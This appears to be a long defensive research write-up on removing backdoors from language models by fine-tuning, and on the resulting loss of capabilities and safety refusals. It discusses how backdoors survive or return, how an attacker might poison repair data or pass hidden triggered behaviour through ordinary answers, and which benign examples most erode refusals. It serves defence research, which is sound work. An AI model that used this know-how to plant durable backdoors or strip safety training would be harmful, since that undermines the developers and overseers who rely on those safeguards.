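Training hard enough to remove a backdoor usually reduces a model's capabilities somewhat, as it did in the 8B and 70B Llama models. The size of the loss depends on the learning rate and on which model wrote the training answers. Training on a few hundred examples can sometimes reverse most of the loss.

### What a higher learning rate costs

Two recent papers measure the capabilities lost in ordinary fine-tuning, without backdoors. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, trained three small models to do medical calculations from patient notes, using about 10,000 worked examples. From each run they kept the checkpoint with the best medical score and averaged its scores on instruction following (IFEval), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval).

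| Model | Medical score, 1e-6 → 5e-6 | General score, 1e-6 → 5e-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion weights | 49.5 → 54.6 | 62.0 → 33.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 54.8 → 57.8 | 78.4 → 54.3 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 55.9 → 55.1 | 67.3 → 26.6 |
| Average | 53.4 → 55.8 | 69.2 → 38.1 |

On average, the higher rate gained 2.4 points in medicine and cost 31 points elsewhere.

Lin and colleagues also derive a bound on forgetting. If training lowers the loss on the new data by Δ, the loss on text that the model already handled well rises by at most

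k₁Δ + k₂Δ²λ

where λ is the effective step size and k₁ and k₂ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps lower this ceiling, but the first term remains however small they are. In a second result, the largest safe step is proportional to 1/√s, where s is the average number of tokens per example that the model finds unlikely. Pirate answers are full of such tokens. If they contain four times as many as ordinary answers, the largest safe step is half as big.

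The paper's own remedy is to give unlikely tokens less weight in the loss. At a learning rate of 5e-6, this raised the average general score from 38.1 to 50.2, while the medical score fell only from 55.8 to 54.2. The method would probably work badly for pirate training, because the unlikely words are the ones that change the model's style. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones preserved more general ability (64.4), but it would move a defender's model back towards the backdoored one.

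In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found that, at any given training loss, models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had lost more general ability. This ruled out the explanation that higher rates do more damage simply because they train the model further. They fine-tuned four models of 1 billion weights on a public set of assistant conversations, in batches of 256, with a constant rate after 20 warm-up steps. Each run lasted until the loss on held-back conversations stopped improving or the run reached 30,000 steps. They measured general ability with six multiple-choice tests, and all the models lost some.

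To find out why, Rofin and colleagues measured how far the main directions of the model's internal activations had rotated from the original ones. Within a single step, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly. If doubling the step size doubles the rotation but reduces the loss by only 1.5 times as much, reaching the same loss takes a third more rotation.

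The damage also depends on how the model's pretraining ended. In the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, forgetting over a fixed number of fine-tuning steps jumped for checkpoints taken after the developers began lowering the pretraining learning rate. Rofin and colleagues think the falling rate leaves the model in a more sharply curved region of the loss surface, where each fine-tuning step does more harm. A fine-tuning learning rate that one model tolerates may therefore be too high for another of the same size.

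### Why a defender can't follow this advice

Both papers recommend low learning rates, and Rofin and colleagues advise using the smallest one that still teaches the new task well enough. This is bad advice for removing a backdoor. The rate of 1e-6 is a twentieth of the one at which every backdoor in Li and colleagues' BERT experiment still worked, and a thirtieth of the full-weight rate that failed on the undistilled 8B Llama model. These ratios are rough because they compare different models, but none of the removal experiments suggests that a rate this low would work.

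The conflict arises because the two papers evaluate a learning rate by how well the model learns something new. A model often has little new to learn from a defender's clean data, but the defender still needs to change it. At the same loss on clean data, a higher rate changes the internal representations more, which helps remove a backdoor but also damages the model's other capabilities.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) shows that a higher learning rate can do much more harm even when learning rate times steps stays the same. Sheikh compared two versions of a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, both of which solved about 95% of test problems. The first had been trained on the same mathematics solutions about eight times each, and the second had seen many different solutions once. Sheikh then trained both on everyday instructions, using LoRA. After 60 updates at 1e-4, the first model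 had lost 13.1 points more than the second. After 20 updates at 3e-4, it had lost 36.2 points more. The second model stayed within two points of its starting score in both runs, so the higher rate mainly hurt an ability that was already fragile. A defender usually doesn't know which of a model's abilities are fragile in this way.

### Answers written by another model

Training on off-model data can itself damage a model's capabilities. In experiments from 2026, researchers used LoRA to train various models on other models' answers to the everyday prompts in Alpaca, then tested them on 200 problems from each of four tests. Scores on MMLU and IFEval mostly held steady, but some models did much worse on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, especially on the harder problems. The training data contained almost no mathematics, and filtering out the few simple sums made no difference.

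The researchers considered four explanations. The simplest is that imitating a weaker model makes a model weaker, but Qwen models also got worse when they learned from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which are stronger. A line fitted to all pairs of models predicted a substantial loss even when the two models in a pair were equally good.

Two results count against another possible explanation, that improbable text changes the weights erratically. How improbable an answer was under a model correlated only weakly with how much harm it did to that model. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the other model were also more improbable than its chat answers but did much less harm.

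A third idea was that the training acts like random noise in the weights, which would damage the model on every kind of input. To test this, the researchers mixed two sets of examples, one labelled "mode A" with the model's own answers and one labelled "mode B" with the other model's answers. Afterwards the model did worse at mathematics in mode B but not in mode A, whereas random damage would have made it worse in both.

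The researchers favour the remaining explanation, which is that the model adopts a reasoning style it is bad at using. Qwen models normally lay out their mathematics with headings and typeset formulas, and they stopped doing so after training on answers from an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Their developers had trained them to solve problems in the first style and not in the second. Several results fit this account:

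- Giving the retrained Qwen model the opening of an answer by the original Qwen improved its performance quickly. The same openings helped Llama models much less.
- Some Qwen3 models can reason in a separate block before they answer. Training them with the block switched off, and switching it on again for the test, did less damage.
- Putting ten of the other model's answers into the prompt during training, and leaving them out at test time, reduced the loss in two large models but helped less in two others. In a control, the prompt instead held ten answers by a 30-billion-weight Qwen model, which never helped.
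- A little training on the model's own earlier answers to chat prompts usually restored its mathematics quickly.

The last result is the strongest, because a small number of chat answers can't teach a model mathematics from scratch. Still, style may not explain all of the lost performance. After full-weight training, the 70-billion-weight Llama model did badly in both modes and recovered only partly. When the researchers let a retrained Qwen model try each olympiad problem 64 times, the gap between it and the original model narrowed but did not close.

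Learning to talk like a pirate seems to do almost no harm to a model's capabilities. Models that wrote pirate answers under a system prompt, and were then trained on those answers without the prompt, lost little except on IFEval. A defender could also have the suspect model write its own pirate answers, but these experiments involved no backdoors, so it is unknown whether training on such answers removes a backdoor as well as training on another model's answers does.

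This result is hard to square with a general law of forgetting that Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose. According to the law, forgetting depends on how much the model's outputs change on the prompts of the new task, measured as

E[KL(π₀‖π)]

where π₀ and π are the output probabilities before and after training, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, and E is the average over prompts. In a small image classifier this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for three measures of weight change. In language models it explained 71%. A model that switches to pirate speech changes its answer to nearly every prompt, so its divergence should be large, and yet the loss was small. Nobody measured the divergence in that experiment, but the law may not hold for changes of style.

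Shenfeld and colleagues also found that models forget less when they train on answers they have just generated. Reinforcement learning, which works this way, improved a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on new tasks while hardly changing its older abilities. Sampling the model's answers and training only on the correct ones did about as well. Training that disturbs old behaviour so little will probably leave a backdoor in place too, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning is a better way to remove one.

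### Repairing the damage with the model's own answers

If the model seems less capable largely because its style has changed, restoring the style should restore the ability. Before removing the backdoor, the defender collects the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts. After removing it, they train the model on those answers for a few steps.

Researchers tested the repair on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights, using the same fifteen triggers and behaviours as the study in the worked example. They planted each backdoor with full-weight training, then removed it by training on pirate answers from the 8-billion-weight Llama model at a learning rate of 3e-4. On average, adding the repair gave a clearly better trade-off curve than pirate training alone. They also checked a subset of the backdoors every 10 steps. Both the mathematics score and the removal seemed best after the first 10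 steps (320 examples), with little rise in the backdoor behaviour.

The order seems to matter. In another version, half of the removal data was the model's own answers, with a special tag on their prompts. That version did worse than pirate training alone.

Sheikh found equally quick recovery in a model with no backdoor. After the harsher instruction training, the fragile model solved 59.3% of the problems. One update on 32 of the original model's correct solutions to new problems raised this to 84.7%, and five updates closed 98% of the gap to the comparison model. Twenty updates on chat answers that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics worked just as well. All of this training used LoRA, and recovery after full-weight training may be slower or less complete.

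A defender can express the result of a repair as the share of the loss that it recovers:

R = (score after repair − score after removal) / (original score − score after removal)

If a model scored 80% originally, 60% after the removal and 76% after the repair, R is 0.8. The remaining 4 points may be real damage, or the repair may have been too short.

The repair should be short because it could bring the backdoor back. The backdoor returned in the 70B Llama models when researchers trained them to stop talking like pirates, and the repair also trains a model back towards its normal way of answering. A sensible procedure is to save checkpoints after 5, 10 and 20 steps, measure the test backdoors at each, and use the earliest checkpoint that recovers enough capability.

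### Whether the answers can carry the backdoor back

The repair data come from the backdoored model, so training on them might bring back the behaviour that the defender removed. The defender cannot rule this out by reading the answers. In one experiment, researchers told a model to love a particular subject and to answer concisely, then filtered out references to that subject. The remaining answers looked like ordinary short replies, but models trained on them still acquired the attachment, even when a Gemma model wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 was trained on them. The researchers also made a version in which the attachment appeared only after a passphrase.

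In the fifteen-backdoor test, the repair brought back little of the backdoor behaviour, but nobody had tried to poison the repair answers. An attacker who expected this defence could train the model to leave traces of the backdoor in its ordinary answers. More capable models may also become better at passing on hidden behaviour through such answers.

Using few examples limits how much an attacker can hide in them. The researchers who tested the repair suggest going over a small set 10 to 100 times, though their own runs used only new examples. In Sheikh's experiments, the model that saw 579 solutions about eight times each looked fine until its next fine-tuning, when an ordinary pass over 8,544 instructions lowered its score from 95.4% to 86.0%. About three passes did no such harm in the two harsher tests on the same model. A repair with dozens of passes could leave a model that scores well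 when the defender hands it over but loses its reasoning ability when someone else fine-tunes it.

If a trusted earlier version of the model exists, it is a safer source of answers for repair training than the suspect model. Its style should be close to the suspect model's, and if the attacker planted the backdoor later, the earlier version never learned it. This approach is untested, but it takes no more effort than using the suspect model's answers.

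### Is a backdoor fragile because it was learned last?

A model acquires its capabilities throughout training, but in most of these experiments it learned the backdoor at the very end. Perhaps fine-tuning removes any recently learned behaviour first. If so, the experiments provide little evidence about older backdoors, and the good trade-off curves partly reflect the order of training.

The fifteen-backdoor study included a control for this. The researchers trained the 8-billion-weight Llama model on the MMLU test questions until it had memorised answers, and then gave it full-weight pirate training. It forgot very little. At a higher learning rate of 5e-5 it forgot more but still kept most of the answers, so fine-tuning does not always erase the most recent learning first.

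However, memorised answers are an easy case. They may need only small changes to the weights, and training a model to talk like a pirate on chat prompts doesn't train it against giving single-letter answers to exam questions. A backdoor is a harder case because its behaviour conflicts with the new style on the same prompts where training changes the model's responses.

A harder skill gave the opposite result. Sheikh taught the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to multiply five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens, which it could almost never do before. The best version solved 66.3% of new problems. Twenty updates on everyday instructions at a learning rate of 3e-4 erased the skill, although the same treatment left ordinary mathematics intact in a model that had seen each solution once. The original model could solve most of a small sample when given four times as many tokens, so the updates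 may have erased only a shorter way of working out the answer.

Backdoors are therefore probably fragile partly because the model learned them recently, at least when the behaviour is complex. This is also true of the test backdoors that a defender plants, since they are always the last thing the model learned. An attacker's backdoor from pretraining could survive fine-tuning that removes all of them.

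### A minimal set of capability tests

MMLU takes little compute to run and is familiar, but it is a poor choice as the only test. A model can answer each question with one token, so the score hardly changes when the model loses the ability to reason at length. The control with memorised answers also shows that a model that has seen the test questions can keep a high score through aggressive training, and a defender rarely knows whether a suspect model has seen them.

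A larger set can have the same gap. Rofin and colleagues used six tests, all multiple-choice. Shenfeld and colleagues also used six, including programming and instruction following, but none required long mathematical reasoning. For a general-purpose chat model, the following set is about the smallest that covers the losses described above.

| Test | What it can reveal | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
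| MATH-500 | Loss of long reasoning | By difficulty level, with a generous token limit |
| Olympiad problems | Loss that easier problems hide | Several attempts per problem |
| IFEval | Loss of instruction following | With items that the new style breaks counted separately |
| HumanEval | Loss of programming ability | By running the code |
| MMLU | Loss of factual knowledge | Alongside the other tests, never alone |
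| The model's intended task | Loss that matters to its users | On examples outside the clean data |

Reasoning models need two more measurements: how often the model writes out complete reasoning, and how accurate it is when it does. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on chemistry answers that contained no separate reasoning. The model then scored 80% on school mathematics. It wrote out complete reasoning for only 60% of the problems, but it got 98% of those right, so much of the apparent loss of ability may have come from skipping the reasoning. In chemistry, the model's score rose during the same training even though it stopped writing out complete reasoning altogether, so a good score doesn't prove that a model still reasons in writing.

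The defender should therefore record how often the model reasons before answering, and test it both with and without the reasoning block already opened. Testing only without the block opened can miss damage. After Sheikh's instruction training, neither of the two models opened its reasoning block on its own, and their scores differed by only 9.7 points. With the block opened for them, the difference was 35.4 points. If the clean data contain empty reasoning blocks, leaving those blocks out of the loss helps preserve the model's habit of reasoning. Twist and colleagues found that this worked well in three of their four models, on mathematics problems, programming problems or both.

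Scores on small tests are noisy. A score of 80% on 200 problems has a standard error of 2.8 points, and the difference between two such independent scores has a standard error of about 4 points. Testing every checkpoint on the same problems, and sampling four answers to each problem, makes the comparison more precise.

The defender should run the whole set on the original model, after the removal and after the repair. An early drop may not last. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that other skills declined early in training on long worked reasoning, then recovered as the run continued. Ordinary chat answers contain much less reasoning, so a defender can't count on the same recovery when training on them. If a score is still low after the repair, a second short run on fresh answers can show whether the score is still rising. If it isn't, the defender should treat the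 ability as lost and go back to a checkpoint from before the damage.

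## Measuring and limiting the loss of safety training

A model learns to refuse harmful requests in training, just as it learns a backdoor, so clean fine-tuning can erase both, even if the clean data contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues first reported in 2023 that chat models complied with harmful requests more often after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction sets such as Alpaca. A model can lose its refusals and still do well on tests of reasoning and conversation, so the defender has to measure refusals separately.

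Papers on this problem usually use "attack success rate" to mean the share of harmful requests that a model answers. "Unsafe-answer rate" is a clearer term here because the measure involves no trigger.

### Settings that remove backdoors also remove refusals

Much of the safety loss depends on the training settings. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on Dolly, a public set of about 15,000 instructions with answers. After training with a learning rate of 2e-5 and small batches, the model answered 16.0% of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test. Better choices of learning rate, batch size and number of steps lowered this to 4.6% and raised the model's score on a conversation test from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. When the model was trained on Alpaca instead, adjusting the same settings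 cut unsafe answers from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the conversation score fell from 4.98 to 4.67.

Lower learning rates and larger effective batches worked better, with more epochs to make up for the slower learning. Qi and colleagues had found that the number of epochs made little difference. Kim and colleagues found that this holds at a high rate such as 5e-5, where the damage comes early and stays, but that at a lower rate, unsafe answers fell from 15.6% to 8.6% as training continued.

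Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, looked for the harmless examples that most damage safety. They scored each example by the squared length of its gradient, adjusted the score to avoid favouring very short answers, and trained the same Llama 2 model on the top 100. GPT-4 rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 1 (safe) to 5 (very harmful). The average was 1.18 before training, 1.21 after training on 100 random Dolly examples and 3.71 after training on the 100 selected ones, compared with 3.55 for openly harmful examples. With selected examples, harmfulness rose to a plateau at learning rates above 5e-5.

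There may be no learning rate high enough to remove a backdoor and low enough to preserve refusals. The backdoor in the 8B Llama model that resisted cleaning still worked about half the time after full-weight training at 5e-5, whereas the Llama 2 model was already losing refusals at 2e-5. This comparison is rough because the models differ. LoRA involves a similar trade-off, since it held unsafe answers to 3.7% in the Dolly experiment but is worse than full-weight training at removing backdoors.

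Pirate-style fine-tuning may be especially risky. Pirate answers are improbable under an ordinary chat model, so they probably produce large gradients, which Guan and colleagues used to find damaging examples. They also found that training on answers of fewer than four tokens did a lot of harm. Drawing on earlier work, they explain that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer. Pirate training changes those tokens on nearly every prompt. The capability tests in the worked example did not include harmful requests, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

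The choice of data can matter as much as the settings. When Kim and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another public instruction set, the model answered none of the harmful requests, and with 50,000 examples it answered 0.2%. They could not fully explain the difference. A defender choosing between datasets should therefore first compare their effect on refusals in short runs.

### Why refusals are fragile

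One explanation is that refusals work only in a small region around the original weights, often called a safety basin. Kim and colleagues added random noise to Llama 2's weights. At a noise level of 0.004, the model no longer refused, but its conversation score was declining only slowly. Among their fine-tuned models, those whose weights had moved further tended to give more unsafe answers.

The basin seems to be much narrower in some directions than in others. In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed an alignment direction by subtracting the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version. They then measured how far they could move the safety-trained model before it became unsafe. For Llama 2, this distance was 13 times as great along the alignment direction as along a direction learned from harmful examples. The ratio was 44 for Qwen2 and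 67 for Gemma 2. These results don't show that harmless training moves a model in the harmful direction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, provide some evidence that it does. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and took the change in its weights, V, as the danger direction. Then they trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model on 5,000 Dolly examples and tracked the projection

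p(t) = (θ_t − θ_0)·V / ‖V‖

where θ_0 and θ_t are the weights at the start and after t steps. The projection rose from 0 to about 6 while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. After that the drift slowed, but the score dropped below 1. Moving a model directly along V also made it less safe, so the direction does affect refusals. However, any training on questions and answers may produce some of the same weight changes, so part of the drift could be harmless.

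A defender needs to test refusals throughout a fine-tuning run, because safety may collapse early or late. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that most of the collapse happened in the first 50 to 250 steps of training on code, finance and medicine. If safety can also collapse late, a model that still refuses harmful requests halfway through a run may not do so at the end.

Another view is that refusals disappear through ordinary catastrophic forgetting. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) safety-trained a Llama 2 model themselves on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on one harmless task. The rate of unsafe answers reached 66.0% after training on school mathematics and 46.4% after programming, but only 6.2% after film reviews. Methods designed to prevent forgetting greatly reduced these rates. That fits the explanation but does not prove it, because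 practising refusals during training would probably help whatever the cause. The model's brief safety training may also have been easier to forget than a commercial developer's.

In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model to answer harmless prompts it would have refused makes it refuse less in general. They inserted alarming keywords into harmless instructions and kept the ordinary answers. With four keywords scattered through each prompt, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model refused 91% of the prompts before training, and afterwards it answered 69% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. With the same keywords in a block at the end, it refused 94% before training but afterwards answered only 5% of the harmful requests. It had apparently learned to answer these prompts by ignoring the end, without becoming much less likely to refuse harmful requests.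 Each result comes from a single run, but the difference is very large.

In their experiments, ordinary clean data did only modest damage. A defender can lower the risk further by running the clean prompts through the suspect model first. If it refuses a harmless prompt that the dataset answers, that example is a good candidate for removal. (The exception is when the defender suspects that the backdoor itself causes refusals.)

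Lost refusals may be fairly easy to restore. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) trained three code models on harmful examples until they complied with 97% to 98% of harmful requests in one test. Simple classifiers reading the models' internal activations could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, which means the models still represented the difference. Training on harmless data is milder, so it probably leaves this information in place too.

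### Where the backdoor overlaps with refusal

Removing a backdoor can also damage refusals directly if the backdoor and the refusals depend on the same internal directions. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, from October 2026, measured this in the 4-billion-weight versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The backdoor direction is the average difference between the model's internal activations with and without the trigger. The main refusal direction is the average difference between its activations when it refuses harmful requests and when it complies. Three more directions capture other ways refusals vary.

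The researchers measured how much the backdoor direction overlaps with the four refusal directions together, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (the backdoor direction lies entirely within their span). A random direction would score about 0.04 in models of this size.

- For a backdoor that makes the model insult the user, the overlap was 0.40 in Gemma and 0.59 in Qwen.
- For one that makes it refuse harmless requests, it was 0.62 and 0.86.
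- For one that inserts a secret key into code, it was 0.19 and 0.17.

When the researchers removed only the insult backdoor's direction, unsafe answers rose by 14 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. Their full method protects the refusal directions. Let b be the backdoor direction, with length 1, and let the columns of R be the four refusal directions. The method first takes the part of b that lies outside the refusal directions,

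u = b − RRᵀb

and then changes each weight matrix W to

W_new = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖²

The new matrix's output has no component along b, and its components along the refusal directions are unchanged. After further corrections for changes in earlier layers, the rise in Gemma was 5.8 points. Greater overlap makes u shorter and requires a larger edit. At an overlap of 0.86, the edit is about twice as large as with no overlap. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can measure the overlap only for test backdoors.

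The same study measured both backdoors and refusals after ordinary clean fine-tuning. It also repeated the training on the same 100 examples with the known trigger inserted into every prompt. The table gives percentages averaged over two triggers.

| Model and backdoor | Attack success after clean training | Attack success with trigger inserted | Unsafe answers: before → after clean training | Unsafe answers with trigger inserted |
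|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insults | 11 | 0 | 56 → 40 | 46 |
| Gemma, refusals | 100 | under 1 | 6 → 12 | 21 |
| Gemma, secret key | 97 | 88 | 23 → 37 | 36 |
| Qwen, insults | 2 | under 1 | 47 → 34 | 39 |
| Qwen, refusals | 96 | under 1 | 3 → 6 | 21 |
| Qwen, secret key | 99 | 88 | 25 → 28 | 25 |

The models did not always lose the backdoor and their refusals together. Clean training mostly removed the insult backdoor and made both models safer, perhaps because the data used to plant it contained no refusals and had already damaged their safety training. In Gemma, the secret-key backdoor survived clean training, while unsafe answers rose by 14 points. That backdoor overlapped little with refusal, so such overlap isn't the only cause of safety loss.

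The refusal backdoor is the clearest case in which removing a backdoor directly weakened safety training. Training without the trigger left the backdoor in place and raised unsafe answers by 6 points in Gemma and 3 in Qwen. Training on the same examples with the trigger inserted, at the same learning rate and for the same number of steps, removed the backdoor but raised unsafe answers by 15 points in Gemma and 18 in Qwen. This also fits the explanation by Wang, Hu and colleagues, because the model was learning to answer prompts that it would have refused. Some of the lost refusals may have come from the backdoor itself, even though the researchers designed the data used to plant it to prevent this.

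CROW, a harsher defence in the same study, combined a learning rate of 1e-3, five times the rate of the clean training, with a penalty on differences between neighbouring layers. In Gemma, it cut the secret-key backdoor's success to 1%, but unsafe answers rose from 23% to 52%. In Qwen, unsafe answers rose from 25% to 37%, and the backdoor still worked 91% of the time. These results can't be attributed to the learning rate alone because the penalty may also have contributed.

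### Protecting refusals without protecting the backdoor

Most methods for preserving refusals keep the model close to its original weights or outputs. That makes sense when the original model is trusted, but here the original model contains the backdoor. None of the studies cited below tested these methods on a backdoored model that a defender was trying to clean, so what follows about backdoors is inference.

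#### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues keep a running average of the weights during training. After each step they update it to

θ_avg,t = ηθ_avg,t−1 + (1 − η)θ_t

where θ_t is the current set of weights and η, here, is the share kept from the old average (not the learning rate). In the Dolly experiment, unsafe answers fell from 16.0% to 2.7%, with a conversation score of 4.33 compared with 4.46. At η = 0.4 the unsafe answers disappeared, but the conversation score fell to 3.29.

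The paper gives η as 0.1 in one place and 0.25 in another. Under its formula, the original weights' share of the average after t steps is ηᵗ, which for η = 0.25 is below one in a million after ten steps. A share that small could not keep a model near its starting point, so the actual procedure may differ from the published formula. The formula as written would need η close to 1. With η = 0.999, for example, the original weights still make up 5% of the average after 3,000 steps.

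Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original weights mostly undoes the backdoor removal. If the original weights make up 30% of the average, the final model is only 70% as far from the original as the fine-tuned model was. Where the curvature term dominates, the damage to the backdoor falls to 0.7², or 49%, of its earlier level. Averaging is the reverse of extending the weight change beyond the end of a run, and it helps only if the refusals recover before the backdoor does. Averaging with a trusted earlier model is more promising, because that model has the refusals without the backdoor.

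#### Mixing in refusals

A more direct approach is to add harmful requests with refusals to the clean data. Guan and colleagues found that as few as five of these safety examples reduced the harm from the 100 examples they had selected. Adding more explicit refusals reduced it further, but adding more examples from a set with many neutral answers could make the model slightly more harmful. Kim and colleagues found that mixing in safety data reduced unsafe answers from 16.0% to 4.8% on Dolly and from 18.5% to 9.8% on Alpaca.

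The effect of extra refusals on a backdoor probably depends on what the backdoor does. If it makes the model comply with harmful requests, refusals directly oppose it. Souly and colleagues intended their German questions with English answers as a stand-in for this kind of data. However, in the study of backdoors built to last, replaying clean film reviews helped preserve a backdoor that targeted film reviews. Refusals without the trigger might similarly teach the model to refuse normally and comply only when the trigger is present. If the backdoor instead causes refusals, extra refusals might also reinforce the attacker's output.

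Adding refusals to the fine-tuning data is the best method to try first, because it does not force the weights to stay close to those of the suspect model. The refusals should come from a trusted model or from people. The defender should do the same fine-tuning run with and without them, and compare the results on several kinds of planted backdoor.

#### Methods from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without it forgetting the earlier ones. Alssum and colleagues adapted several of its methods and got the following results, in percent.

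| Method | Unsafe answers after mathematics | After film reviews | After programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 18.9 |

Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty on changes to each weight,

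½λ Σ_i F_i(θ_i − θ_i,old)²

where F_i estimates how much the refusals depend on weight i. It would protect any backdoor that relies on the same weights. It is also unreliable at protecting refusals. In *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, it reduced unsafe answers only from 14% to 9.5% after medical training and from 81% to 78.5% after financial training.

Learning without forgetting penalises changes in the model's final internal activations on the new data. These data do not contain the trigger, so the penalty does not directly preserve the model's response to it. But pirate-style fine-tuning works by changing how the model responds to ordinary prompts, and the penalty would resist that change.

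Dark experience replay stores a small set of harmful requests together with the scores that the original model gave to every possible next token. During training it adds

λ‖f_θ(x) − z‖²

to the loss, where f_θ(x) are the current scores on request x and z are the stored ones. This gives more information than a written refusal. As with the repair data, a trusted earlier version is a safer source than the suspect model.

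A-GEM also stores refusals but uses them only to correct the training gradient. If the clean gradient g_c opposes the refusal gradient g_s, so that g_c·g_s is negative, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

g_new = g_c − (g_c·g_s / ‖g_s‖²)g_s

The one-step formula suggests how this correction affects the backdoor, whose gradient is g_b. Suppose that g_s has length 1, g_c·g_s = −0.4 and g_b·g_c = −0.2, so that an uncorrected clean step weakens the backdoor. If the backdoor and refusal gradients partly agree, with g_b·g_s = 0.5, the corrected product g_b·g_new is −0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0, so the step does no first-order damage to the backdoor. If they disagree, with g_b·g_s = −0.5, the product is −0.4, which doubles the damage. A-GEM might therefore help remove a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests but preserve a backdoor that makes it refuse. The defender can measure all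 three products for test backdoors.

#### Staying in a safe direction

Yang and colleagues add a penalty to the loss for weight changes outside the alignment direction d:

λ‖ΔW − CΔW‖², where C = d(dᵀd)⁻¹dᵀ

The matrix C picks out the part of the change ΔW that lies along d, and the penalty applies only to the rest. When 10% of the training data were harmful, the method reduced unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0%, while accuracy on sorting news articles stayed at 84.3%. It also worked over a wider range of learning rates than two defences that add safety data, so it might suit someone who needs a high rate.

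The penalty has two drawbacks for removing a backdoor. First, the alignment direction d covers few of the vast number of directions in which a model's weights can change, so the penalty may resist most of the weight changes that would remove the backdoor. Second, if the defender computes d from the suspect model, the backdoor becomes part of the direction that the penalty leaves free. To avoid this, the defender would need to compute d from the publisher's own versions of the model with and without safety training.

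*Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* constrains the outputs instead. It searches for small disturbances that make the model's outputs differ most from those of a frozen, safety-trained copy, and trains the model to reduce the difference. It also penalises changes in the most vulnerable layers. The rate of unsafe answers was between 2% and 4% after training on code, finance and medicine, compared with 4.5% before. But if the frozen copy has the backdoor, the search might find disturbances that act like the trigger, and the training would then restore the attacker's output. With a trusted copy, the same search could help remove the backdoor.

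The study also shows why these methods need testing even when no backdoor is present. Vaccine, an earlier defence against harmful fine-tuning data, raised the share of unsafe answers after medical training from 14% to 99%.

### A test plan for refusals

The defender should run these tests on the suspect model before training and at every checkpoint afterwards, along with the capability tests.

1. **Harmful requests.** Use at least 500 requests across many subjects, and include disguised ones. After Dolly training with the best settings, the Llama 2 model answered 4.6% of AdvBench's direct requests but 49% of the disguised requests in another test. With 520 requests and an unsafe-answer rate of 5%, the standard error is about 1 percentage point.

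2. **A judge that reads the whole answer.** Many studies count an answer as safe if it contains a phrase such as "I cannot". A refusal in pirate speech may contain none of these phrases, and a harmful answer may contain one by accident. (The list that Kim and colleagues used includes "Hello!".) Record refusals and harmful answers separately, because a broken model that writes nonsense does neither.

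3. **Over-refusal.** Test harmless requests that look dangerous, such as those in the public sets XSTest and OR-Bench. When 10% of the mathematics training data were harmful, dark experience replay kept unsafe answers at 2.3%, but the model refused 14.4% of such harmless requests. Ordinary fine-tuning left that figure at 1.3%. Learning without forgetting did better, with 2.7% unsafe answers and 3.0% unnecessary refusals, although it failed when 20% of the data were harmful.

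4. **An unbackdoored control.** Give a trusted model the same data, learning rate, schedule and number of steps. If the suspect model's unsafe answers rise from 4% to 19% and the control's from 5% to 12%, the training accounts for about 7 of the 15 points. The other 8 may come from removing the backdoor or from other differences between the models.

5. **A matched control for each test backdoor.** Planting a backdoor can itself weaken refusals. Make the control from the same starting model and the same planting examples, but give the triggered prompts ordinary answers. The two models then differ only in the backdoor, and comparing them before and after cleaning isolates the cost of removing it.

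6. **Refusals with the trigger present.** Add each test trigger to some of the harmful requests. A model may refuse normally and still comply when it sees the trigger, especially if refusals were part of the clean data.

If refusals fall too far, developers can restart fine-tuning with refusals making up 1% of the clean data, then 5%, and choose the smallest share that keeps enough refusals without preserving the test backdoors. If every share that keeps enough refusals also preserves the test backdoors, they can remove the backdoor first and then restore refusals in a short second run, using answers from a trusted model. They would then need to measure the test backdoors again.

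## Judging whether the backdoor is gone

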